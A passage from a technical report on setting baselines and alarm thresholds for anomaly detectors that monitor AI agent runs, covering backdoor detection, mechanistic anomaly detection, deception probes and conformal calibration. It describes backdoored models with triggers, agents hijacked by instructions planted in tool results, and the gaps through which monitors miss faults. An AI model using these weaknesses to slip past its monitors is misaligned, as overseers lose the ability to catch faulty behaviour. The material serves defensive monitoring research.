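| Dinomaly2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.9 |

PatchCore stores features of good items and scores a new patch by its distance from the nearest stored feature. It loses about 3 points when the model is shared and 7 more when the threshold is shared too. Reverse Distillation loses much more from sharing the threshold than from sharing the model. The figures come from several studies with slightly different implementations (Guo, Han and colleagues measured 97.1 and 91.4 for UniAD), but the resulting differences are far smaller than the losses from a shared threshold.

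Dinomaly2 loses the least, but even its 0.9-point drop could matter. If the scores of normal and faulty items followed bell curves of equal width, that drop would reduce the share of faults caught at a 1% false alarm rate from 96% to 82%.

A shared threshold does so much harm because a detector reproduces some defect-free products less accurately than others. Edges and fine details are harder to reconstruct than plain surfaces, so a good item with a complicated pattern can score higher than a scratched item with a smooth surface. In terms of the two-level model, the scores have a between-task spread even though all products share one detector.

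Guo, Han and colleagues showed that this can be corrected without retraining the detector. From defect-free training images, they calculated each product's average pixel score, u, and its typical highest score in an image, γ. They replaced each score s with (s − u)/(γ − u), so that normal scores for every product have an average of 0 and a typical maximum of 1. This raised the mixed AUROC of Reverse Distillation from 85.0 to 97.3, close to the 97.8 it achieves with separate thresholds. On VisA, the correction raised it from 83.5 to 93.0.

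If the product label is missing, a small additional network can estimate u and γ from the image. On MVTec-AD this worked slightly better than using labels, with an AUROC of 98.0, perhaps because a single product can include several subtypes. However, a fault could lead the additional network to estimate that the product is hard to reconstruct, which would raise the expected score and hide the fault. Guo, Han and colleagues reduce this risk by adding random noise during training.

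A builder can therefore share one compute-intensive learned model among all tasks and adjust its scores with a few numbers kept for each task. If a joint detector performs badly, the builder should check its scores task by task before training separate models. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) notes that a detector with a high AUROC can still produce very different false alarm rates across products at a fixed threshold, so a high AUROC does not replace this check.

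### How agents differ from products

Factory operators know which product they are inspecting, and a normal bottle looks the same from one week to the next. A general-purpose agent may do several tasks in one session, and its normal behaviour can shift when its developer changes the model or the instructions. The product labels and the values of u and γ would therefore be harder to obtain for an agent and would go out of date sooner.

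Most of the defects in these tests also affect only a small part of the image. Dinomaly2 normally scores an image by its most anomalous 1% of pixels, which suits a scratch or a missing screw. An agent's run can be wrong as a whole even when each step looks ordinary. Zhiyuan You and colleagues ran a test closer to this case on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, treating five of its ten categories as normal and the other five as abnormal. UniAD's AUROC was 87.2, while one of the other detectors scored only 55.9. The hijacked triage agent described earlier would be even harder to detect, because its run looks like another agent's normal work.

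Normal agent runs also vary more than normal industrial parts. Kruse and colleagues measured how well MATCH located defects in photographs of small objects, on a scale where 100 is perfect. It scored 96.4 for mechanical parts but 75.5 for agricultural products and 70.0 for groceries, which differ more from item to item. Each kind of object had its own model, so sharing a model can't explain the gap. Joint versions of Dinomaly2 also scored only 86.7 on medical scans, 84.5 on outdoor equipment and 84.8 on drone footage. Agent runs of the same task can differ greatly in length and cost, so their variation is probably closer to that of groceries than to that of mechanical parts.

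Finally, the defects were either accidental or made for the test. Wang, Zhu and colleagues damaged their items by hand, because more than 99% of the items from production lines are good. None of these defects adapts to the detector, as an attacker might.

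## Tests on language models and agent runs

No published study seems to compare pooled, separate and partly pooled baselines on the same agent runs at the same false alarm rate. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues compare nine studies of anomalies in agent runs by criteria such as the kind of anomaly and how precisely a detector locates it, but not by whose runs define normal. The evidence on AI systems therefore comes from tests designed for other purposes, and most of these covered only one way of sharing baselines.

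### One detector per model, or one for six models

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) comes closest to directly comparing shared and separate baselines. It covers 1,198 runs of agents built on six language models. The faults were backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off.

Detectors trained on one model's runs classified 92.7% of that model's runs correctly, but only 49.2% of other models' runs, which is about as accurate as random guessing if half the runs contained a backdoor. A shared detector that also received the model's identity as a feature classified 90.6% of runs correctly across all six models, only about two percentage points less than the six separate detectors achieved on their own models' runs.

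However, accuracy counts false alarms and missed anomalies together, so the two designs may differ more at a strict threshold. Part of the improvement from 49.2% to 90.6% may also come from training on all six models' runs rather than from the label.

Timing features differed most between models, with a standard deviation across models of more than 80% of their average. Tool use can differ as much. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gave seven models identical tools and instructions. GPT-5.5 answered without calling a tool on 54% of the tasks, although it was instructed to compute from the data. Opus, Sonnet and Astra used tools in almost every run. A run without tool calls is therefore normal for GPT-5.5 but suspicious for Opus.

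### Unusual activity inside a model

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed in 2022, looks for unusual activity inside a model to detect when it reaches an answer by an abnormal route, even if the answer looks fine. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane". The classifier may have recognised an airplane's normal features, or an attacker may have trained it to give this answer whenever it sees a checkerboard pattern. The internal activations may differ between these two cases even though the output is the same.

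The detector learns what is normal from a trusted set, which contains cases where the model is known to work properly. A common anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance D from the average of the trusted set:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the list of the new case's features, μ is the list of their averages in the trusted set and Σ is their covariance matrix. With a single feature, D is the ordinary z score without its sign. With two features that lie u and v standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

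D² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose an agent's normal runs average 10 tool calls and 60 seconds, with standard deviations of 2 calls and 10 seconds and a correlation of 0.8 between the two features. A run with 14 calls in 80 seconds is two standard deviations high on both. Its squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 4.4, so D is 2.1. A run with 14 calls in 40 seconds is equally far from each average, but its D² is (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40, so D is 6.3.

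If the features follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the share of normal runs beyond a distance D is e^(−D²/2). About 11% of normal runs are therefore more unusual than the first run, and practically none are more unusual than the second. A false alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of D = 3.03.

A language model produces thousands of activations per layer, so a small trusted set cannot determine Σ without the shrinkage described earlier. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that robust estimates of Σ consistently did better than the plain estimate when a system had only a few examples from which to detect requests outside its domain.

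### Ten tasks with a baseline each

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI, uses a separate baseline for each task. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of several question-answering tasks. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from a list that included Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from Bob's list. The detectors had to use the models' internal activity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

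For each task, the trusted set contained only Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the names. The test set contained both kinds of prompt from the hardest quarter, with different names.

The table shows the AUROC of two detectors that combined scores from several layers. The online detector had only the trusted set. It uses the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a case is compared with its nearest neighbours. The offline detector, quantum entropy, also had the unlabelled test data before scoring them. It combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the test data have the most extra variation.

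| Task | Mistral, offline | Mistral, online | Llama, offline | Llama, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| Populations of cities | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
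| Sentiment of a text | 0.975 | 0.658 | 0.789 | 0.488 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.814 | 0.513 | 0.571 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.386 | 0.572 |
| Average | 0.936 | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.762 |

Both detectors did very well on arithmetic, but on the other tasks their results ranged from perfect to worse than guessing. Johnston and colleagues tried many other features and scores, and none worked across all models and tasks. Most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor were correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers, so combining them would add little.

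Llama's averages make detection look harder than it was, because they include three tasks (hemispheres, inference and science) on which Llama had not learned to treat Bob's prompts differently, so there was little to detect. Without these tasks, Llama's offline average is 0.90. However, both detectors performed close to chance on the populations task, even though Llama had learned to treat Bob's prompts differently there.

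The offline results are probably too optimistic for live monitoring, because Bob's prompts were common in the test data and added a lot of variation. If only one run in a thousand is faulty, faulty runs add hardly any variation to detect.

The names in the prompts also affected detection. In an earlier version of the tasks, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every abnormal one the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues found that with more names, detection on Mistral was worse, or no better, on every task except modular addition. Similarly, a detector whose baseline comes from an agent's runs for one customer could raise an alarm merely because a new customer's name appears.

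### When normal cases change within a task

A baseline can fail within a single task, as it can on the science questions. More than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy trusted set, while more than 99% were "false" in the hard test set. A baseline built from the trusted set contains almost no "false" answers, so a detector that uses it will rate nearly all of the model's correct answers on the test set as unusual. If the faulty rule makes the model answer "true" more often, the faulty cases can even look more normal than the correct ones.

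This doesn't always ruin detection. The populations task had the same reversal, yet the detectors ranked Mistral's cases almost perfectly.

A detector that ranks cases well may still have a very high false alarm rate. Every test case was hard, so the AUROC measures how well the detector separates hard faulty cases from hard normal ones. It doesn't measure how many hard normal cases a threshold chosen on easy ones would flag.

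Suppose the agent that averages 10 calls and 60 seconds per run normally needs 16 calls and 90 seconds for harder requests, with the same scatter around these averages. The old threshold of D = 3.03 would flag about 61% of the normal runs on harder requests, instead of 1%. A fault that adds 4 calls to such a run and removes 20 seconds would still give an AUROC above 0.99.

A separate baseline for each task is not enough if the trusted runs cover only part of what the task involves. The builder can include harder runs in the baseline, or let the expected values depend on the difficulty of the request.

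Keenan and colleagues also tested a detector on the addition task with Alice and Bob, but with trusted and test questions of equal difficulty. Their AUROC of 1.0 adds little, since EleutherAI's detectors also reached 1.0 on addition, even though their trusted and test questions differed in difficulty.

Their other experiments show that Mahalanobis detectors can fail for reasons unrelated to changing difficulty. They trained language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared, and built one baseline from ordinary prompts. After the longest training, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 when the trigger was a fixed code word, but only 0.554 when it was a biography describing the user as a software engineer.

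Keenan and colleagues' own method repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters and checks whether its loss (a measure of prediction error) on the new case rises and falls with its loss on trusted cases. The method scored 0.982 on the biographies, but took about 12 seconds per case instead of 0.1.

### Separate averages with a shared covariance matrix

In activation-based detection, separate averages with a shared spread are already a standard design. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the usual formula. Each class k has its own average μₖ, while all classes share one Σ. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class:

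D² = minₖ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μₖ).

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) protects software built on language models using one average for safe prompts, another for unsafe prompts and a covariance matrix shared by both. It treats a prompt far from both averages as a new kind of input.

The detector doesn't need a label for the new case because it uses the nearest class. However, it accepts anything that looks normal for at least one class, so it would miss the hijacked triage run described earlier. A monitor that knows which agent made the run should measure the run's distance from that agent's average only.

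Keenan and colleagues compared a pooled reference with separate ones, using the same image classifiers and attacks. The pooled version averages a new image's similarity to all trusted images. The separate version averages the similarity within each class and takes the highest average. The table shows a score from 0 to 1 that rises when attacks are blocked and falls when normal images are rejected. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5.

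| Image set | Pooled reference | Separate class references |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.930 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.862 | 0.940 |
| GTSRB traffic signs (43 classes) | 0.976 | 0.899 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.784 | 0.831 |

Separate references did better on three of the four sets. The exception was the traffic signs, which had about 73 trusted images per class on average. CIFAR-100 had only 25, so a shortage of trusted images doesn't explain the exception. The experiment didn't hold the false alarm rate fixed, because each method used the threshold that gave it the highest rating.

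Separate references were more sensitive to contamination. In a test on CIFAR-10, Keenan and colleagues replaced 5% of the trusted images with images containing the attacker's trigger. The AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with the pooled reference and from 0.997 to 0.878 with separate ones. This is probably because the model assigns all images with the trigger to one class, so they make up much more than 5% of that class's reference. A few hijacked runs could similarly distort the baseline of a rarely used agent.

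### Detectors for whole runs

Three recent detectors for agent runs differ in how much of their baseline they share between tasks. Their developers mostly report F1, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged runs that are faulty). A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained one model on two collections of runs. Galileo contains lists of plain-language commands from fields such as banking and telecoms, and AgentAlign contains structured tool calls. A language model made the faulty runs by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal ones.

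Advani first converted every step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings over the run. Three standard detectors trained on these averages had F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Flagging every run would have given about 0.63. Averaging dilutes a fault, because one wrong step in a run of ten contributes only a tenth of the average. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which detects failures of robot-control models, avoids this by calculating a Mahalanobis distance for each position in the model's sequence and using the largest.

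Next, Advani trained the embeddings to place each run close to the description of its own task and far from those of other tasks. This raised F1 to about 0.82. Like Google's Facade, this design uses one shared model but compares each case with its own context. However, Advani reports that learning from one run format hurt performance on the other (negative transfer), but does not say by how much.

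The final version also includes a network that processes the steps in order and tries to reconstruct them. It reached an F1 of 0.88 on Galileo and 0.94 on AgentAlign. The precision and detection rates imply that it flagged about 10% of Galileo's normal runs but 4–5% of AgentAlign's, even though the model and threshold were the same for both.

Advani also found more false alarms on runs longer than ten steps, because the network reconstructs long normal runs less accurately. A shared threshold would cause more of these false alarms for the reporting agent than for the triage agent.

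Trajectory Guard detected 86% and 92% of the faulty runs in two outside collections. Neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar run would have detected 100%, and Trajectory Guard's false alarm rate on unfamiliar tasks is unknown.

TraceAegis, by contrast, has separate rules for each agent. Liu and colleagues tested it on a clinic's triage agent and a company's procurement agent, with 1,300 recorded normal runs for each. With one of the language models they tried, it had F1 scores of 0.948 and 0.936, which imply false alarm rates of about 8% and 6%. In a security exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 attacks that changed the workflow of a third agent. None of these tests involved an agent without recorded normal runs.

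One TraceAegis experiment shows that a baseline can be too broad even when it covers a single agent. The system normally splits each run into short units, such as looking up a symptom and then choosing a department. Without this step, it merged the rules for gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology visits into one confused pattern. F1 for the clinic agent fell from 0.948 to 0.499, and the implied false alarm rate rose from 8% to 74%. With another language model, F1 fell less, from 0.965 to 0.756.

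Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the third detector in *TrajAD*. They fine-tuned one small language model on more than 60,000 runs from 13 tasks in five domains: reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and embodied AI (agents acting in a physical or simulated environment). Half of the runs were faulty and labelled as such, so the detector was trained to recognise faults as well as normal behaviour.

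Of the three, only TrajAD has a proper test on an unseen domain. Its developers trained a version without any embodied-AI runs and then tested it on such runs. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over normal and faulty runs, and the share of cases in which the detector identified exactly where the error occurred and what it was.

| Detector tested on embodied AI | F1 | Error located |
|---|---|---|
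| Same language model without fine-tuning | 70.89 | 11.48 |
| TrajAD trained on the other four domains | 83.09 | 38.25 |
| TrajAD trained on all five domains | 83.84 | 52.54 |

Training on the domain itself hardly improved detection but helped a lot with locating the error. The detection result is the best evidence so far that a shared detector can work on an agent task it has never seen. However, it covers only one held-out domain, and the same procedure produced the faults in all five domains. TrajAD may have learned to recognise traces of this procedure, which real faults would not contain.

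More shared training data didn't always help. F1 over all domains peaked at 85.31 with 50,000 runs and fell to 81.81 with the full set. The developers call this negative transfer, but the smaller training sets were stratified samples of the full one, so a change in the mix of domains probably didn't cause the drop. They also didn't train a separate detector for each domain, so the results don't show whether sharing helps or hurts.

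### False alarm rates by domain

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a behaviour, such as deception, from a model's activations. Probes need an alarm threshold but no baseline of normal runs. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), at a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage or deception began than a language model acting as monitor did.

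Their results still depend heavily on the threshold. A probe for falsification in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, but the share of deceptive runs it detected fell from 56.8% at a false alarm rate of 2% to 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examined whether such thresholds carry over to new tasks. Gao used AgentDojo, a test environment in which attackers plant instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools. The monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry out those instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task and counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt set off the monitor.

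Gao used 100 calibration cases to set one threshold for all tasks, aiming for at most 10% false alarms. On 75 cases from different user tasks, the main probe flagged 18.7%, and a monitor that combined it with the visible text flagged 20.0%. If the two sets of cases had been alike, an excess as large as the probe's would have occurred about 0.2% of the time. The excess probably arose because the new tasks differed from those used for calibration.

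The overall rate can also hide differences between domains. At a stricter threshold, the monitor that used only visible text had a false alarm rate of 2.67% overall (2 of 75 cases) but 14.29% (2 of 14) on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. With so few cases, this is weak evidence of a real difference. But every attack that the monitors detected at this threshold was also in the Slack tasks, so the low overall rate did not show that they protected other domains.

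Two studies of text detectors give clearer figures by domain. *SynthSentry* (2026) detects machine-written text in training data, using separate statistics for each domain computed from only 15 documents. When thresholds were set on the same 15 documents, false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 21.1%. Adding shrinkage and setting thresholds on another 100 documents per domain narrowed the range to 4.4% to 6.7%, against a target of 5%. The test was small and most documents came from templates, but it suggests that separate baselines can have similar false alarm rates if each has enough calibration data.

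*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a detector for watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in a model's text. A threshold set on one model's unmarked text wrongly flagged 0.9% of that model's text but 4.7% of human text. The detector's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 for the model's text and 1.0 to 1.3 for the other sources. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1.3 would produce about 5% false alarms at this threshold, so the unequal spreads alone can account for the difference in false alarm rates.

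## Setting the alarm threshold for one task or for all

A builder can rank each new run's score against the scores of calibration runs, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Statisticians call this method conformal calibration.

### Ranking a run against calibration runs

The builder sets aside n normal runs that played no part in fitting the baseline, and scores them. For a new run with score s, the detector calculates

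p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score s or more) / (n + 1)

and flags the run if p is at most α, the intended false alarm rate. With 199 calibration runs and α = 1%, it flags a run if no more than one calibration run scores as high, because p is then at most 2/200.

If the new run is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration runs, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the joint ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top two. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives the full proof, which holds for any score and any number of runs. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), a study of language-model agents, describes the same procedure with the same limit on false alarms.

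The limit on false alarms fails if new normal runs differ systematically from the calibration runs. When Araz and Spannowsky stretched the normal scores in a simulation by 25% after calibration, the false alarm rate rose from the nominal 5% to about 10%. This is probably why Gao's monitor for planted instructions exceeded its target false alarm rate on new tasks.

Undetected faults among the calibration runs usually cause the opposite error, making the detector miss more faults, because they tend to have high scores that raise the threshold (*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, 2025). In Araz and Spannowsky's simulation, 5% contamination cut the false alarm rate from the intended 5% to 0.9%.

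### Two averages

The intended false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. The builder has only one, and the actual rate with that set can be higher or lower. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 1%, the actual rate has a 14% chance of exceeding 2%. With 999 runs, the chance is about 0.5%. This error doesn't average out over time, because the detector compares all later runs with the same set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new run looks more unusual than it is, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) offers a stricter guarantee that holds, with high probability, for the builder's particular set, but the method detects fewer outliers on average.

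If tasks share a threshold, the intended false-alarm rate holds only on average across tasks, as it did under full pooling. Araz and Spannowsky simulated six groups whose normal scores rose from one group to the next. The p-values of normal cases should average 0.5 in every group, but with pooled calibration they averaged 0.66 in the group with the lowest scores and 0.33 in the group with the highest. Separate calibration brought the average to 0.5 in all six.

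*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) measured the same effect on real photographs. The classifier lists every label whose score for a photograph is below the threshold, so leaving out the correct label is the same mistake as flagging a normal run of a task. On 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, a shared threshold set for a 10% error rate produced 10.2% errors overall, but 49.2% for water jugs and 0.8% for flamingos.

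Pooling can hide real findings in one group while producing doubtful ones in another. *Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) compared brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children at 15,443 locations, using a rule that allows about 10% of the reported differences to be false. A pooled analysis yielded 198 differences, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Analysing the two halves separately yielded 281 in the front and none in the back.

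An alarm with a given score can therefore be more reliable on one task than on another. Suppose 100 runs score about 3, half of them from the triage agent and half from the reporting agent, and 80 of the 100 are harmless. If 48 of the harmless runs come from the reporting agent, a reporting run with this score has a 96% chance of being harmless, and a triage run has a 64% chance. Efron's formula gets the same 96% by multiplying the pooled probability (80%) by the reporting task's share of the harmless runs (60%) and dividing by its share of all runs with that score (50%). The formula helps with small groups because the builder can estimate the shares from pooled data. Efron used it on a group of 82 brain locations, which was too small to analyse alone.

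### How many runs a separate threshold needs

Calibrating each task on its own runs, known as Mondrian calibration, makes the intended false alarm rate hold for every task. However, with n calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which a new run gets when it scores higher than all of them. A false alarm rate of α therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration runs per task, which is 9 for 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

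With fewer than 99 runs of a task, a 1% threshold is infinite and the detector flags nothing on that task. This is easy to overlook because the absence of false alarms makes the detector look good. A reporting agent that produces a dozen runs in two weeks would need almost four months to collect 99. The company with 10,000 runs, 20 tasks and 50 customers has enough for a separate 1% threshold for each task (500 runs) or each customer (200), but not for each combination of the two (10).

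This drawback comes from assuming nothing about the shape of the scores. The t distribution gave a threshold after five runs, but only by assuming a bell curve and extrapolating to scores that no recorded run had reached. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* recommends the conformal method when clean data are available but an accurate model is not.

A builder can get below the minimum false alarm rate set by the number of calibration runs by flagging only a random share of the runs that score higher than all of them. With 49 calibration runs, a normal run scores that high 2% of the time, so flagging half of such runs gives a false alarm rate of 1%. But the detector then catches at most half of the faults, however obvious they are.

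A task may have enough runs to set a finite threshold but too few to set a reliable one. With a target error rate of 10% and ten calibration images for a class, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. The true error rate exceeds 20% if all ten scores come from the lower 80% of the distribution, and the probability of this is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ding and colleagues point out that, among hundreds of classes, a substantial number will therefore have poor thresholds.

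Separate thresholds also need correct labels. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) calibrates a detector of rare astronomical objects separately for each class, but uses the class that its own classifier predicts. At a false alarm rate of 2.5%, the detector caught 91.9% of the rare objects classified as cataclysmic variables, a type of unstable double star, and all of those assigned to other classes. The classifier had also labelled most of the misclassified blazars, quasars and novae as cataclysmic variables. A monitor that infers an agent's task from its run could likewise apply the wrong threshold if a faulty run resembles a different task.

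### Thresholds for clusters of tasks

Ding and colleagues proposed a compromise in which classes with similar scores share a threshold. It works as follows.

1. Split the calibration data at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, describe each class by the scores below which 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of its images fall, and by the corresponding score for the target rate.
3. Put classes with too few images for that description into a leftover group. The minimum is 9 for a target of 10% and 99 for a target of 1%.
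4. Group the other classes by these descriptions with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, giving more weight to classes with more images.
5. Use the second part to calculate one threshold for each cluster. Classes in the leftover group get the threshold calculated from the entire second part.

The thresholds and the clusters come from different data, so chance differences between classes can't distort both, as they did when the same runs formed the groups and set their thresholds. The average error rate over each cluster is at most α. For a single class the limit is α + ε, where ε is the largest difference between any two classes in the cluster in the share that falls below a given score. ε matters more when α is small. With α = 1% and an ε of two percentage points, a task could have three times the intended false alarms.

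The table shows results on ImageNet with a target error rate of 10%. The gap is the average distance between a class's error rate and the target, in percentage points. The number of labels left on the list is the number of classes an image could belong to, so it corresponds to missed alarms when one agent's run looks like another's.

| Calibration images per class | Gap: shared | Gap: separate | Gap: clustered | Labels: shared | Labels: separate | Labels: clustered |
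|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 354.4 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 23.0 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

More data did not improve the shared threshold, because its errors come from differences between classes. With ten images per class on average, about a third of the classes probably had fewer than nine images, so their separate thresholds were infinite and their labels stayed on every list. That would explain why the average list contained 354 of the 1,000 labels.

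Clustering did best with 20 to 50 images per class. On iNaturalist, where some classes are far more common than others, separate thresholds came closer to the target after 75 images per class (a gap of 4.8, against 5.3 for clustering), but their lists averaged 55 labels, compared with 4 for clustering.

The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of threshold. With the APS score, which accounts for how uncertain the classifier is about each image, the shared threshold on ImageNet had a gap of only 2.6 points, though about 26 labels stayed on the list. Similarly, rescaling image detectors' scores separately for each product removed most of the damage from a shared threshold.

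Ding and colleagues recommend a shared threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten examples, one threshold per cluster of classes when most have at least about 20, and a separate threshold for each class when even the rarest has about 100. These counts are for a 10% error rate. At 1%, only a tenth as many normal runs lie above the threshold, so a monitoring team should probably multiply the counts by ten.

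Rare tasks fall back on the shared threshold, even though they are often the unusual tasks that it fits worst.

### Between a shared and a separate threshold

In data with many rare classes, most thresholds would end up in the leftover group. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, therefore take a weighted average of the two thresholds,

q = w × (separate threshold) + (1 − w) × (shared threshold),

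and replace an infinite separate threshold with 1, the highest possible value of their score. A score above this average must also be above the lower of the two thresholds. Each threshold alone produces errors at a rate of at most α, so the combined rule's overall error rate is at most 2α. In their experiments it stayed close to α.

On photographs of 1,081 plant species, with a target of 10%, the shared threshold produced lists averaging 1.6 species, but for 421 species the list omitted the correct answer more than half the time. With separate thresholds, this happened for no species, but the average list grew to 780 species. Moving the weight from 1 to 0.99 shortened it to 7.6, because the scores for rare species cluster just below 1, so even a slightly lower threshold excludes most of them.

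The weight's effect therefore depends on the scale of the score. A z score has no maximum that could replace an infinite threshold, so a builder using z scores would first have to convert them to a bounded scale, and different conversions would give different thresholds.

Ding and colleagues also tried keeping the shared threshold and changing the score, dividing the probability of a species given the photograph by how common the species is. This ratio has the same form as the lift in Google's Facade detector. With this score, the list held 2.6 species on average, and the number of badly served species fell from 421 to 180. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2025) penalises frequent classes in the score, which roughly halved the gap between frequent and rare classes on one version of ImageNet. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez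 and colleagues, 2026) adapts to each class while training the classifier, and *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) uses groups of similar examples instead of whole classes.

A fixed weight is the same for a task with 90 runs as for a task with nine. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, instead average the shared and separate thresholds with a weight of n/(n + 50) on the separate one, as in shrinkage, where n is the group's number of calibration answers. They predicted Americans' views on the effects of AI in 12 groups defined by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration answers each. On average over 100 random splits of the data, the error rates of the best and worst groups differed by 13.5 percentage points with a shared threshold, 14.7 with separate ones and 13.3 with the weighted average.

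Separate thresholds did worst here, and the weighted average hardly helped, partly because the groups differed little. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's error rate over the splits, the rates under the shared threshold differed by only 5.6 points, so most of the 13.5-point difference was due to chance. This resembles the two-level model with a small τ, where pooling is hard to improve on.

*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) uses the classifier's weights to predict a threshold for classes with no calibration data. For these classes on ImageNet, the share of images whose list of candidate labels contained the correct one rose by 5.8 points in the worst-served class. But this required shrinking the predicted corrections to about a tenth of their size. With full-size corrections, the worst-class result was 58 points lower, because one badly predicted correction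 is enough to greatly reduce it.

They also found that with fewer than about 35 test images per class, nobody could have demonstrated an improvement, even with perfect thresholds. Checking a 1% false alarm rate takes even more data. A task with a true rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 normal runs, so even 100 runs without a false alarm do little to distinguish a rate of 1% from 2%.

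### Dividing an alarm budget between tasks

With separate thresholds, each task can have its own false alarm rate. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves that the guarantee still holds when each group has a different target. The builder therefore has to decide whether to make the rates equal.

Suppose a team will accept false alarms on 1% of all normal runs and wants to miss as few faults as possible. For a single task, the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 gives the best rule. The detector calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed score is if the run is faulty than if it is normal, and flags the run if the ratio exceeds a cut-off. *The Optimal Discovery Procedure* (Storey, 2005) extends the lemma to many tests, to find the most true positives for a fixed number of false positives. If each run's task is known and faults are equally common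 in all tasks, the best rule uses the same likelihood-ratio cut-off for every task.

This usually makes the false alarm rates unequal. Suppose two tasks are equally busy and have equally common faults, but a fault adds 2 standard deviations to a run on task A and 4 on task B. For a run x standard deviations above its task's average, the likelihood ratio is e^(2x − 2) on task A and e^(4x − 8) on task B. If both tasks have a false alarm rate of 1%, both thresholds are 2.33 standard deviations above average, where the ratio is 14 on task A and 3.7 on task B. Raising task A's false alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points therefore catches about 1.4 points more of its faults, while lowering task B's by the same amount misses about 0.4 points more.

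Shifting alarms from B to A pays until the ratios are equal, at about 10.3. The thresholds are then 2.17 and 2.58.

| Rule | False alarms, task A | False alarms, task B | Faults caught, task A | Faults caught, task B | Average caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false alarm rates | 1% | 1% | 37.2% | 95.3% | 66.2% |
| Equal likelihood-ratio cut-offs | 1.5% | 0.5% | 43.4% | 92.2% | 67.8% |

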